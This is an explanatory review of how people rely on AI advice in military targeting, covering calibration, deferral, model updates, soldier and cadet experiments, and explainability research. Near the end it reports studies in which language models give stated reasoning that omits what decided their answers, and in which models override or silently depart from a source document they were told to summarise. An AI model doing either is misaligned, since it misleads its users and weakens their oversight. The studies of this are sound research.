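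Better calibration alone has had less consistent effects. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites one user study in which people did better when the system's confidence scores were skewed towards over- or underconfidence, and another in which scores helped equally whether or not they were calibrated. It also cites a possible explanation by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez that a person may have information about a case that the system lacks. A score calibrated only on the system's inputs does not account for that information.

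The rule can fail badly when a system is overconfident. The experimental Air Force program was 90 per cent confident in its answers but right only about 25 per cent of the time, so its answers would have passed the 0.86 threshold. With the invented payoffs, staff who followed the rule would have lost an average of 2.75 points per case, when they could have earned 0.30 by ignoring the program.

### Users, time and changed conditions

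The model also assumes a rational user who either accepts an answer or starts afresh. People often blend a system's advice with their own view, and may give the advice too much or too little weight. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models this blending, especially when the human and the AI rely on the same evidence. Suppose an analyst and a detector both mistake the same shadow for a launch rail. Their agreement adds no new evidence, but the analyst may treat it as independent confirmation and become more certain.

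In this model, a more capable AI can make the human less accurate. This can happen when she already has more than half of the AI's evidence, trusts the AI fully and ignores the overlap between its evidence and hers. The effect is small, since by the model's formula a person who is right 84 per cent of the time alone would drop to about 83 per cent at worst. The paper also applies the model to data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. They gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight that a rational user would have given it, and GPT-4o alone was more accurate than people using it. In that setting, users' distrust limited how much the stronger system helped them, and a weaker one would not have solved the problem.

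P also depends on the staff having time to check the one case in five that it flags. If they have no time and accept everything, P scores only 0.25 points per case, compared with 0.60 for H. To match H's score, they must check about two-thirds of the flagged cases. A force that plans to use a system like P therefore needs enough analysts for its busiest day, when flagged cases may arrive faster than the staff can check them.

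Distribution shift can erase P's lead in two ways. If conditions worsen and P flags half of all cases instead of a fifth, its average falls to 0.60 even if every flag is correct, and the staff have two and a half times as much checking to do. New errors that P does not flag are worse. P loses its whole lead if its accuracy on unflagged cases falls from 98 to 93.5 per cent, and the staff might not notice the new errors because they have learned not to check those cases. Both calculations favour H by assuming that the shift does not affect it.

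Bansal and colleagues warn that their accept-or-solve policy "can be dangerous" in real settings because it has the user stop deliberating whenever the system is confident, and even a system with a good record can fail in unexpected ways when the context changes.

### Systems that abstain or defer

In the accept-or-solve model, the user decides which cases to check. Developers can also build this decision into the software. A system that *abstains* gives no answer when a case looks too hard. A system that *defers* sends the case to a human, and its designers take that person's likely performance into account. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces research on learning to defer to Madras and colleagues, who proposed it in 2018 as a way to make joint decisions more accurate and fairer. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag showed how to jointly train the part that answers cases and the part that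 routes them.

Abstention is useful when dropping a case does little harm. If the staff in the invented example dropped the cases P flagged, at no gain or loss, they would average 0.72 points per case, still more than H's 0.60. But a launcher that nobody examines may fire. If each dropped case loses more than 0.6 points, H is the better choice.

Deferral avoids this loss by giving the hard cases to a human analyst. Ignoring the time she spends, the best rule is to send her a case when she is more likely than the system to get it right. This differs from sending her every case on which the system's confidence is low. If an image is so blurry that the system would be right 60 per cent of the time and the analyst 50 per cent, the system should classify it.

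This rule is hard to follow because, as Nalisnick and colleagues prove, routing is optimal only if the routing software can distinguish the cases the human should decide from the rest. The more specialised the human's expertise, the finer the distinctions the software has to make. At the extreme, the software would have to contain so much of her knowledge that she might no longer be needed.

The system cannot follow the rule when an officer has information that it lacks. Suppose a liaison officer has learned by phone that an allied convoy will use a certain road tonight. The detector labels the vehicles on it as enemy launchers with high confidence. The routing software has only the images, and in most images like these the detector is more accurate than the officer, so it does not send her the case. More training on images cannot fix this. She would have to tell the system what she knows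 or be able to see and overrule its answers.

Another problem arises when the machine and the human each have only part of the answer. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) illustrates this with an artificial task in which the correct label depends on two clues, one available to the machine and the other to the human expert. Neither can always find the label alone, and choosing between their answers discards half the information. A targeting staff could easily be in this position. A detector may identify a launcher from above but not whose it is, while an officer knows which army holds the valley but has not seen the vehicle. The staff need to combine both pieces of information, but a system that assigns each case to either the detector or the officer prevents this.

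### When an upgrade makes a team worse

Users have to learn a system's recognisable weaknesses, and an update can make what they have learned wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95 per cent accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor may now make worse decisions about these patients than she did with the less accurate version.

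They call an update *compatible* with a user's expectations if it introduces no errors in the cases where she rightly trusted the old version. To test whether compatibility matters, they hired online workers to play a game in which an AI called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one lost 16. The workers could also pay for a perfect answer, which left them with nothing for that round. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, so accepting every label earned nothing on average. The workers could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares. They learned this more easily when the pattern of errors involved few features and no randomness.

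The game lasted 150 rounds, and halfway through, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. Teams did better when the update only removed errors, but when it also introduced errors of a new kind, they did worse than teams whose Marvin had not been updated, because the workers had to relearn when to trust it. The researchers made the true labels random so that nobody could become good at the task itself, which isolates the effect of learning Marvin's errors. Trained analysts, however, would have their own judgement to fall back on and might notice new errors sooner.

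The imaginary corps would face the same problem if it replaced its older launcher detector with the newer one. The analysts have learned to check snowy images and accept the rest. The new detector makes half as many errors, but they are spread evenly, so most of them would be in images that nobody checks if the analysts kept this habit. The average score would fall from 0.88 points per image to about 0.80.

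Ordinary retraining can greatly change which cases a system gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples, then retrained them on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit and hospital deaths. Performance improved every time, but the new versions were right on only 40 to 76 per cent of the cases the old ones had got right. The lowest figure was for a linear model of hospital deaths.

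Developers can reduce this disruption by penalizing the new version during training for errors that the old version did not make. In these experiments, a moderate penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, while a strong one made the new system noticeably less accurate. Developers can also retrain users, but updates may come too often for that, and developers often cannot describe the changes in terms that users understand.

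## Do soldiers rely on AI advice too much or too little?

The rule of accepting an answer or checking it assumes that people rely on advice as much as it deserves. In the few experiments with soldiers and cadets, participants mostly resisted wrong AI advice, and in the largest one they were warier of a machine than of a human. Civilians with only seconds to answer followed wrong advice much more often. All the experiments used short simulated tasks, so they are weak evidence of how officers would treat advice from a system they use every day for months.

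### Israeli personnel and simulated strikes

Writers on the law and ethics of these systems often assume that officers will rubber-stamp the machine's recommendations. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tested this assumption in *Black Box Warfare* (2026) through two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They built a close replica of a decision-support system used in targeting. Participants assessed intelligence about a target, supplied by either the system or human intelligence officers, and decided whether to approve a strike. The scenarios differed in how much collateral damage the strike would cause.

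Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human officers than from AI, especially when collateral damage was high. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, adds that he and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, and that more detailed information eliminated the gap between human and AI sources. The article's abstract, which Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reprints, says only that "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion to AI.

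This is the best evidence against the rubber-stamp assumption, because the sample was large and military and the interface resembled a real one. However, a gap between two sources does not show how much people should have relied on either. Suppose officers approve 80 of 100 proposed strikes when a human supplies the intelligence and 70 when a system does, but only 50 of the 100 are justified. These officers would be averse to the system, yet they would still approve at least 20 unjustified strikes based on its intelligence. The gap could also reflect good judgement if the officers have reason to think the system is less accurate than a human.

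*The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, by Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler, describes an experimental survey with simulated scenarios, so a participant's bad choice would not kill anyone. Shereshevsky warns that it is a single study with clear limitations. Its result differs from an Israeli intelligence officer's account of spending about 20 seconds on a proposed target, and wartime pressure may be one reason. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) reports the officer's account together with the military's reply that analysts must investigate each suggestion independently.

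### Cadets, civilians and unfamiliar aircraft

An experiment can measure over-reliance more directly if the experimenters know when the advice is wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used this approach with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the image hidden.

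In most rounds, participants answered, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the experimenters described it as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right about half the time under both descriptions.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience with AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the survey's questions about AI correctly, so the sample included few people with much technical knowledge.

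For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. When the researchers analysed only the trials with wrong advice, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it, the estimated error rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

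The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians, who did barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing loses almost nothing by taking advice, so following the AI may have been reasonable for many of the civilians. Adjusting for practice scores partly corrects for this difference in skill, but five rounds are a rough measure.

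The comparison also cannot show that West Point's training caused the difference. Cadets differ from other students in many ways, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. The civilians took part three years before the cadets, in 2022, when people had less experience with AI tools. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because identifying the aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology.

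Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. This comparison is probably misleading. The study counted anyone who kept their first answer after correct advice as averse. Judging by the totals, this seems to include people whose first answer was already right. The cadets kept their answer in 229 of roughly 260 easy trials with correct AI advice, and given their practice scores, most of them were probably right to begin with. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

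Unlike the Israeli personnel, the cadets treated machine and human advice almost identically, changing their answers in 6.5 per cent of cases with the AI and 6.1 per cent with the human analyst. They paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told it had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. Civilians of the same age made almost no distinction between the two descriptions.

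Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets were better calibrated. The cadets responded sensibly given what they knew, but both kinds of adviser were wrong equally often. A flattering description of a poor system might have misled them too.

### Labels on a gun camera

Trainee officers in Australia gave AI even less weight. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 of them in 2024. Each trainee played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team with a remotely controlled weapon, and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. In each clip, a stranger appeared with a weapon, a camera or a phone. The trainee could click to shoot, but the rules of engagement required them to positively identify hostile intent before shooting.

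Some clips had labels made to look like an AI object detector's output, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the right decision, even though there were many mistakes that correct labels could have prevented. In one set of clips, trainees made the right decision far less often when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle.

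The trainees may have ignored the labels because they knew from their briefing that the labels could be wrong, or because they could see the stranger for themselves. The estimates were also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. The experiment does not show what trainees would do with a detector that finds objects they cannot see, such as a launcher in a radar image.

Warning people that an AI is fallible doesn't always keep them from being misled by it. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) gave 17 participants in a laboratory this warning and told them to make their own final judgement. The participants wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a drone's view of a landscape in poor visibility. A marker over each object turned red if the AI classified the object as a target and blue if not, and participants had about two and a half seconds to respond.

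With correct cues, participants were right about 87 per cent of the time when the cue was instant and 90 per cent when it was delayed. With wrong cues, accuracy fell to 50.2 per cent for instant cues and 61.1 per cent for delayed ones. Baker and colleagues overstate the response to the instant cue by calling it "blind compliance", because accuracy would have been close to zero if participants had always obeyed the wrong cue.

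The instant AI was also less accurate, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of timing. Still, participants had more reason to believe the delayed AI, yet they were better at resisting its mistakes. A likely explanation is that the delay gave them time to form their own view, but 17 people are too few to be sure.

Baker and colleagues then combined the individual responses into simulated teams. When the instant cue was wrong, a team of eight reached the right decision 74 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the delayed cue. People who see the same wrong cue tend to make the same mistake, so adding reviewers helps less than it would if they worked independently. A staff that wants an independent second opinion should get it from someone who has not seen the system's answer.

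In other simulations, people changed their decisions about whether to kill because of advice from an unreliable machine. People can therefore rely too much on such advice even when the imagined consequences are deadly.

### What officers report about their trust

Surveys can reach officers who are rarely available for experiments, but they measure trust rather than reliance. In 2017, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald found that US troops' preference for drones depended on operational risk. When ground forces were under fire, the troops trusted aircraft with a pilot on board more than drones. Brookings' *Trust but verify*, which describes their work, notes that drone operators in particular disputed the findings.

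Paul Lushenko has since studied US officers' trust in AI with a conjoint experiment, a survey in which respondents judge imaginary systems whose features vary. He varied the level of decision-making at which the military used the AI and the kind of human oversight. According to Brookings, the officers' willingness to work with AI depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. An officer might accept a system for one job under close supervision and refuse the same system for another. Lushenko and Robert Sparrow's work on cadets, which Kahn and colleagues cite, similarly describes support for AI in theory alongside conservative views about its proper use.

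In the West Point experiment, cadets and civilians had nearly the same average score on a scale of trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 out of 1), but the cadets followed wrong advice about half as often. Answers to individual questions revealed more than the average scores did. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while many more civilians agreed than disagreed. A force that wants to know whether its officers over-rely on a system would learn more by giving them some wrong answers in an exercise and counting how many they accept than by asking how much they trust it.

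### When people defer and when they refuse

High stakes seem to make people warier of machines. The Israeli personnel were most reluctant to use the system's information when civilians were at greatest risk, and the American troops preferred a human pilot when soldiers on the ground were in danger. The cadets, whose aircraft task had no such consequences, treated the two advisers alike. But the groups also differed in nationality, experience and task, so stakes may not be the whole explanation.

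Wariness can also be dangerous. An officer who distrusts a correct missile warning may lose the ship, although one who distrusts a proposed strike can usually decline it and spare the people nearby.

*Skill and knowledge.* People who can do the task themselves need advice less and are better able to notice when it is wrong. The evidence on whether knowledge of AI affects reliance is mixed. It did in the sample of 9,000, with the greatest risk among people who knew a little. In the smaller comparison with cadets, knowledge of AI did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice, but that analysis tested for a steady rise or fall and could easily have missed an effect that rises and then levels off.

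A short introductory course in AI could therefore increase automation bias by giving a little knowledge to officers who had none. Practicing the task, with feedback on when the system fails, seems safer.

Short deadlines make automation bias more likely because checking advice takes longer than accepting it. The Australian trainees had about 20 seconds to watch a scene and mostly ignored the labels, while Baker's participants had under three seconds and often followed a wrong cue. These results fit that explanation, but the tasks also differed in many other ways.

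Asking people to judge before they see the advice probably gives some protection against relying on it too much. Everyone in the aircraft experiments judged first, and few changed their answers afterwards. But without a comparison group that saw the advice first, the experiments don't show how much the order helped. A person who has committed to a wrong answer may also be slower to accept a correction. And an officer who must record a view on each of 200 targets before opening the system's recommendations would lose much of the speed the army bought the system for.

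Dobos and colleagues describe *moral buffering*, in which a person leaves a decision to a machine partly to avoid guilt if it goes wrong. This would encourage over-reliance. But Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that people condemn harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. An officer who fears blame may therefore refuse a strike whatever the machine recommends, which would look like algorithm aversion.

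None of the experiments with soldiers varied who would take the blame. In the closest study, *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) asked the US public how much it blamed drone operators for mistakes that killed civilians. Public blame may influence operators, but a survey of the public cannot show how operators behave when they expect to be blamed.

*The system's record.* People watch a system less closely when it is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. People therefore catch a smaller share of a better system's mistakes, but they do not necessarily make more mistakes overall, because the system gives them fewer wrong answers to accept.

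Orders can lead officers to rely too much on AI, just as automation bias can. If a headquarters tells its staff to trust a system more than the system's accuracy warrants, an officer who obeys is not showing automation bias, as Kahn and colleagues point out. Training individual officers to be sceptical would not fix this problem.

### How each bias changes the choice of system

The invented systems H and P, with the same payoffs as before, illustrate the harm these biases do. H is more accurate but expresses the same confidence in every answer, while P flags the fifth of cases in which it performs poorly.

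| What the staff do | Points per case with H | Points per case with P |
|---|---|---|
| Accept unflagged answers, check flagged ones | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Accept everything, including flagged answers | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Check flagged answers and half of the rest | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Check everything | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Automation bias most visibly harms P, which outscores H only if the staff check at least about two-thirds of the flagged answers. The experiments give a rough idea of how often they would. If the staff accepted flagged answers as often as the cadets followed wrong advice (8.3 per cent of the time), P would score 0.74. At the civilians' rate (18.2 per cent), it would score 0.68. If they accepted half of them, as people might with an instant cue and two seconds to respond, P would score 0.52 and H would be the better choice. None of the participants saw flags, which might have made them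 more careful.

Algorithm aversion narrows the difference in how much the two systems help if staff distrust both equally. Staff waste effort redoing good answers, and if they check everything, they gain nothing from either system.

Aversion can change which system does better if it affects one more than the other. The Israeli experiments suggest that people may be reluctant to rely on a system that gives them little detail, which would put H at a disadvantage if it is opaque. But a predictable system's weaknesses are also easy to see. Dobos and colleagues cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err. An officer who keeps seeing P fail in snow may start to distrust it on bare ground as well. If the staff redo more than three-eighths of P's unflagged answers while accepting all of H's, P loses its lead.

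Automation bias appears not to lower H's score in the table because accepting every answer is the best policy when the staff have no other information. In practice they may have some, such as an intercepted message or a row of bus windows in the image. If alert analysts noticed contrary evidence in half of H's errors and solved those cases themselves, without changing its correct answers, H's score would rise from 0.60 to 0.77, close to P's original 0.78. The same alertness would add only about 0.03 to P's score, because P makes fewer unflagged errors. H therefore depends much more on people who keep looking for mistakes, and if Lyell and Coiera are right, its consistent accuracy makes them less likely to keep looking.

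## Do explanations make an opaque system safe to rely on?

H, the more accurate of the two invented systems, does worse than P because the staff can't tell which of its answers to check. Explanations might help them tell. If the software labelled a vehicle "launcher" but highlighted a row of bus windows as the basis for the label, an analyst would reject the label at once. Explanations like this would give the corps H's accuracy and much of P's predictability. Experiments show that explanations can help this way when they identify the real cause of an output, but many don't, and a wrong explanation can be just as convincing.

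### DARPA's programme and an agent with nothing to explain

DARPA planned its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. According to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), the goal was to help end users understand, trust and manage AI systems. Gunning's slides *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017) list the questions a user might ask a system, including "Why did you do that?" and "When do you fail?" An officer who learns why a system made one recommendation may still not know when it will fail.

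One team in the programme found that its AI had no general reasons to explain. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network that learned to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while dodging enemies. It learned by *reinforcement learning*, trial and error with points as the reward. It consistently finished all or most of the first level, about as well as a human. Sometimes it ran towards an enemy and turned into a side street at the last moment, which looked clever.

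The team wanted explanations such as "the agent turned west to avoid the enemy, and would have gone straight on if the enemy had not been there". The second half is a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened if one thing had been different. Anyone can test it by removing the enemy and rerunning the game. When the team made such changes, the agent's reactions followed no consistent pattern.

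After much debugging, Druce and colleagues began to suspect the agent instead of their explanation software. They ran the game with fewer enemies or none, marked parts of the board as already covered, and moved the player elsewhere. The score fell sharply every time, even though some of these changes made the game no harder. The agent had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met and had learned no general rule for choosing between moves. They compare it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so, and who wouldn't know what to do in an unscripted scene.

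No explanation could have made the Amidar agent safe to rely on, but trying to explain its behaviour exposed a weakness that its score did not show. Training on more varied environments reduces this weakness. In another game, agents trained on 10,000 variants of the environment coped with 80 to 90 per cent of new ones, depending on the training method. The Amidar agent was trained with an early method, so its collapse is not evidence that current systems are equally brittle.

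### Planted weaknesses in StarCraft II

Druce and colleagues also used a small custom scenario in the strategy game StarCraft II to test whether explanations help users. A player defended a base with two groups of five marines against waves of three enemies, and could command both groups or hand one to an AI agent. The score depended on how many marines survived and how much damage a supply depot took.

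The researchers deliberately made the agent fail in about a third of the waves. For example, they planted a rule that made the agent stop attacking and walk towards the enemy if an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the number of marines was odd. Players could decide when to use the agent, so they had reason to learn when it failed.

The players received the explanations only after playing. A replay showed each of the agent's actions and the features of the situation that had caused it, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the map. An experimenter led a tutorial, and the players read explanations aloud and said what each one meant. Afterwards the players were better at judging when the agent would do well, and their joint score with it rose. Druce and colleagues found no significant improvement without explanations.

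Besides accepting or refusing the agent's help, some players used their own marines to draw enemies out of the bottom left quarter, which prevented the planted failure. Similarly, a staff that understands a detector's weakness could, for example, ask for a second satellite pass from an angle the detector handles well.

Other players were hard to convince. All had about 50 to 100 hours of experience with StarCraft II, and they expected the agent to behave like the AI in commercial games. A few called it terrible after seeing it fail and were reluctant to use it. Some rejected a correct explanation even though they understood it, because no human would have failed that way.

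Druce and colleagues suggest that a "simpler, more consistent, and less capable AI" may work better in a human-machine team than a more capable and complex one. Their study supports this only indirectly. No participant played with a simpler agent, so the study cannot show how much capability is worth giving up. It shows that people get more from an agent whose weaknesses they understand, and a simple agent's weaknesses are probably easier to learn. But the same result could equally justify keeping the capable agent and explaining it, which Druce and colleagues also recommend.

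The planted weaknesses were also unusually easy to explain. Each had a definite cause that can be stated in one sentence, whereas no one has found a pattern in the errors of the corps's newer launcher detector. In an earlier version of the study, the scenario needed such a sophisticated agent that the team could not explain its behaviour to non-specialists in the hour available. Even simple agents can be hard to explain. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 124 people in which two types of explanation improved understanding when given together, but neither did so alone.

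Charles River Analytics, where Druce works, is continuing the work for the US Air Force under a $1.8 million contract for RELAX (Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Explainability), which is meant to help with mission planning. The company's *New AI framework aims to bring explainability to autonomous decision-making* describes how the team compiles a dictionary of concepts that operators understand, then trains a model of cause and effect to connect the agent's decisions to those concepts. An operator sees which features mattered most and what the agent predicts will happen next.

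In JED's *FTCN Replay* (2025), Druce reports that user studies confirmed all three of the team's hypotheses: users given explanations understood the agent better, were better at choosing when to use it, and trusted it more. JED does not give the number of participants or the size of the effects, and the account comes from the system's developer. The rise in trust is not clearly a benefit, because the agents performed badly in some scenarios.

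### Showing where the system is unsure

Software can also show how uncertain it is about each part of an answer. In theory, this tells a reader exactly what to check. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this on 192 people without medical jobs. Each answered eight hard medical questions with the help of a language model that was right on four and wrong on four. The model's answers were the same for everyone, but a quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw one of three displays:

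- a single score for the whole answer
- a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each step
- the answer with uncertain words shaded in red

Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

The shaded words raised people's agreement with the model from 67 per cent of cases without any display to 73 per cent. Agreement rose from about 83 to 89 per cent when the model was right and from about 52 to 57 per cent when it was wrong. The extra good decisions and the extra bad ones roughly cancelled out.

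Participants who saw the diagram, by contrast, checked the model's answers less than people who saw no uncertainty information, though they agreed with the model no more often. They searched the web in about 25 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the other group, and followed fewer links. One wrote that there was no need to verify because the AI had summarised all the key information. Still, they searched about twice as often when the model was wrong (34 per cent) as when it was right (16 per cent), so the diagram may have helped them choose what to check.

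None of the displays significantly changed how often people reached the right answer, which stayed between 62 and 66 per cent. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that the questions were too hard and the model's uncertainty scores too confident. The displays also differed in how the researchers calculated and drew the scores, so the level of detail may not have caused the differences between groups. For a targeting staff, the main worry is the drop in outside checking. An analyst who studies a detailed diagram of a system's uncertainty may feel she has verified the target when she has consulted only one source.

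### Plausible explanations that are not the cause

Most methods for explaining a neural network build a simplified account of what it did, with no guarantee that the account is correct. A common form is the heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) repeats an example from Rudin with two heatmaps of the same picture, one showing the evidence that it contained a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it contained a transverse flute. The two heatmaps were remarkably similar. A person who saw only the husky map would probably have found it convincing, because it highlighted the dog, but she could not have used it to tell whether the label was right.

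Explanations, like confidence scores, need discrimination, meaning that they should look suspicious more often when the answer is wrong. The invented system H illustrates how much this matters. Suppose the staff find the explanation suspicious for 60 per cent of H's errors and 10 per cent of its correct answers, and solve those cases themselves. They would check 14 per cent of all cases and average about 0.74 points, compared with 0.60 without explanations. If the explanation instead looked suspicious for 14 per cent of errors and 14 per cent of correct answers, the staff would do the same amount of checking but average about 0.56.

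A persuasive explanation could do more harm to P, because its lead over H depends on the staff checking most of its flagged answers. Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which explanations either failed to improve people's reliance on AI or made them rely on it too much. Explanations also made the Israeli personnel less averse to a targeting system, but greater acceptance is useful only if the system is right. The US military would need to know whether explanations help officers reject more of the wrong targets and accept more of the right ones.

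### Do language models' stated reasons drive their answers?

A language model can explain itself in fluent prose, which makes the problem harder to notice. Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The model produces this text in the same way as any other, and the text may leave out what decided the answer, even though it reads like a record of how the model got there.

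Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, look for what caused a model's answer by editing the prompt and running the model again. In one case they asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 runs. Its position therefore affected the choice far more than its popularity did. A staff officer might likewise read that a model recommends the northern bridge because of its firm banks, when the bridge's main advantage was being first on her list. She could check by shuffling the list and running the model again.

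Beyond that single example, the researchers ran a larger test in which other AI models predicted whether a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Neither the model's own explanation of what it had done nor three tools that read the activity inside the network improved these predictions. The researchers then trained models to give better explanations. These helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. The predictors were all AI models, so the effect on human readers may differ.

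Karvonen and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from a 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues, in which models' explanations helped predict their behaviour. Those models classified data in tables, while Karvonen's team studied unexpected behaviour in open-ended conversations. If the difference in tasks explains the different results, a model that sorts maintenance records may give more useful explanations than one that drafts a plan.

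Another way to test written reasoning is to delete individual steps and check whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) did this with 16 models and found that the answer rarely changed for most general-purpose models. OpenAI's o4-mini, which its developer trained to reason by reinforcement learning, was an exception. Deleting a step changed its answer 74 to 88 per cent of the time on five of six tasks, but only 24 per cent of the time on medical questions. A step can be unnecessary and still be true, so these results do not show that the other models' reasoning was false. But they do show that a reader can't tell whether an answer is right by checking one step for mistakes. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that the last part of a chain of reasoning often had little effect on the answer. In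 one set of maths problems, the steps stopped influencing the answer after about the fifth of six.

The omissions matter most when a model departs from its instructions. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined cases in which models were supposed to follow a source document but might override it. In 65 per cent of Claude Sonnet's chains, the reasoning contained an argument that the source was misinformation, followed by an unfaithful answer. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure without mentioning that it was departing from the content. DeepSeek-V3 was faithful in 81 per cent of cases. An intelligence officer who wants an accurate summary of enemy propaganda could catch Claude Sonnet's departure by reading its reasoning, if she remembered that she had asked for a summary and not a fact-check. With GPT-4o, she would have to compare the summary with the original.

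A stated reason is therefore best treated as a hypothesis. Testers can edit the facts it mentions, run the model many times and see whether the answer changes. Chupilkin ran this kind of experiment by adding a sentence about alignment. Karvonen and colleagues have automated the process for about one to two dollars per investigation. That is cheap enough for testing before a system enters service, but an officer with two minutes to approve a strike can't run 30 variations of the scenario.

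### Wood's dog handler

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that explanations are mainly useful to the engineers who design and repair a system. His article is mostly about autonomous weapons, but it also covers systems whose decisions a human approves.

In Wood's view, soldiers need to know when a system will and won't work. Knowing why may help them learn this faster, but a soldier can learn that a missile is unreliable in certain conditions without becoming an engineer. In combat, a short explanation may leave out the factor that caused an error, while a complete one takes too long to read and may require expertise in computer science.

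He also worries that explanations will make armed forces careless. A commander might assume that an operator trained on one system can safely run another because the new one explains its decisions. Officials might treat explainability as a formality when approving a system, and pay less attention to whether anyone can predict its behaviour.

Wood prefers the model of a military dog and its handler. Nobody can read a dog's mind, but a handler who has trained with a dog knows when it will obey and when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist may know more about why dogs behave as they do and still be worse at predicting that particular dog. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, such as sniffing for food that might be there and sniffing for food the dog knows is there. He doubts that a written description would let a stranger do the same. He would therefore assign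 a dedicated handler to each AI system, or to a small group of linked systems, and ideally have handler and AI train together.

The Amidar case fits Wood's argument well, since the engineers benefited from trying to explain the agent. The StarCraft II study fits less well because its explanations helped ordinary users. The researchers found no significant gain from playing without explanations, though a real handler would have far more practice than these players did. The players also studied the explanations between games, when they had time. Wood accepts that explanations might add something to a good human-machine team, and they seem most useful in training.

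A handler could also learn from chosen examples of behaviour. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), participants gave feedback to an agent in a simple grid game, then compared its behaviour before and after an update. They tended to assume their feedback had improved the agent, but demonstrations that highlighted the differences made them better at noticing when the update had done harm. A dog changes little from day to day, but a developer can replace an AI detector overnight, so its handler would need demonstrations like these regularly.

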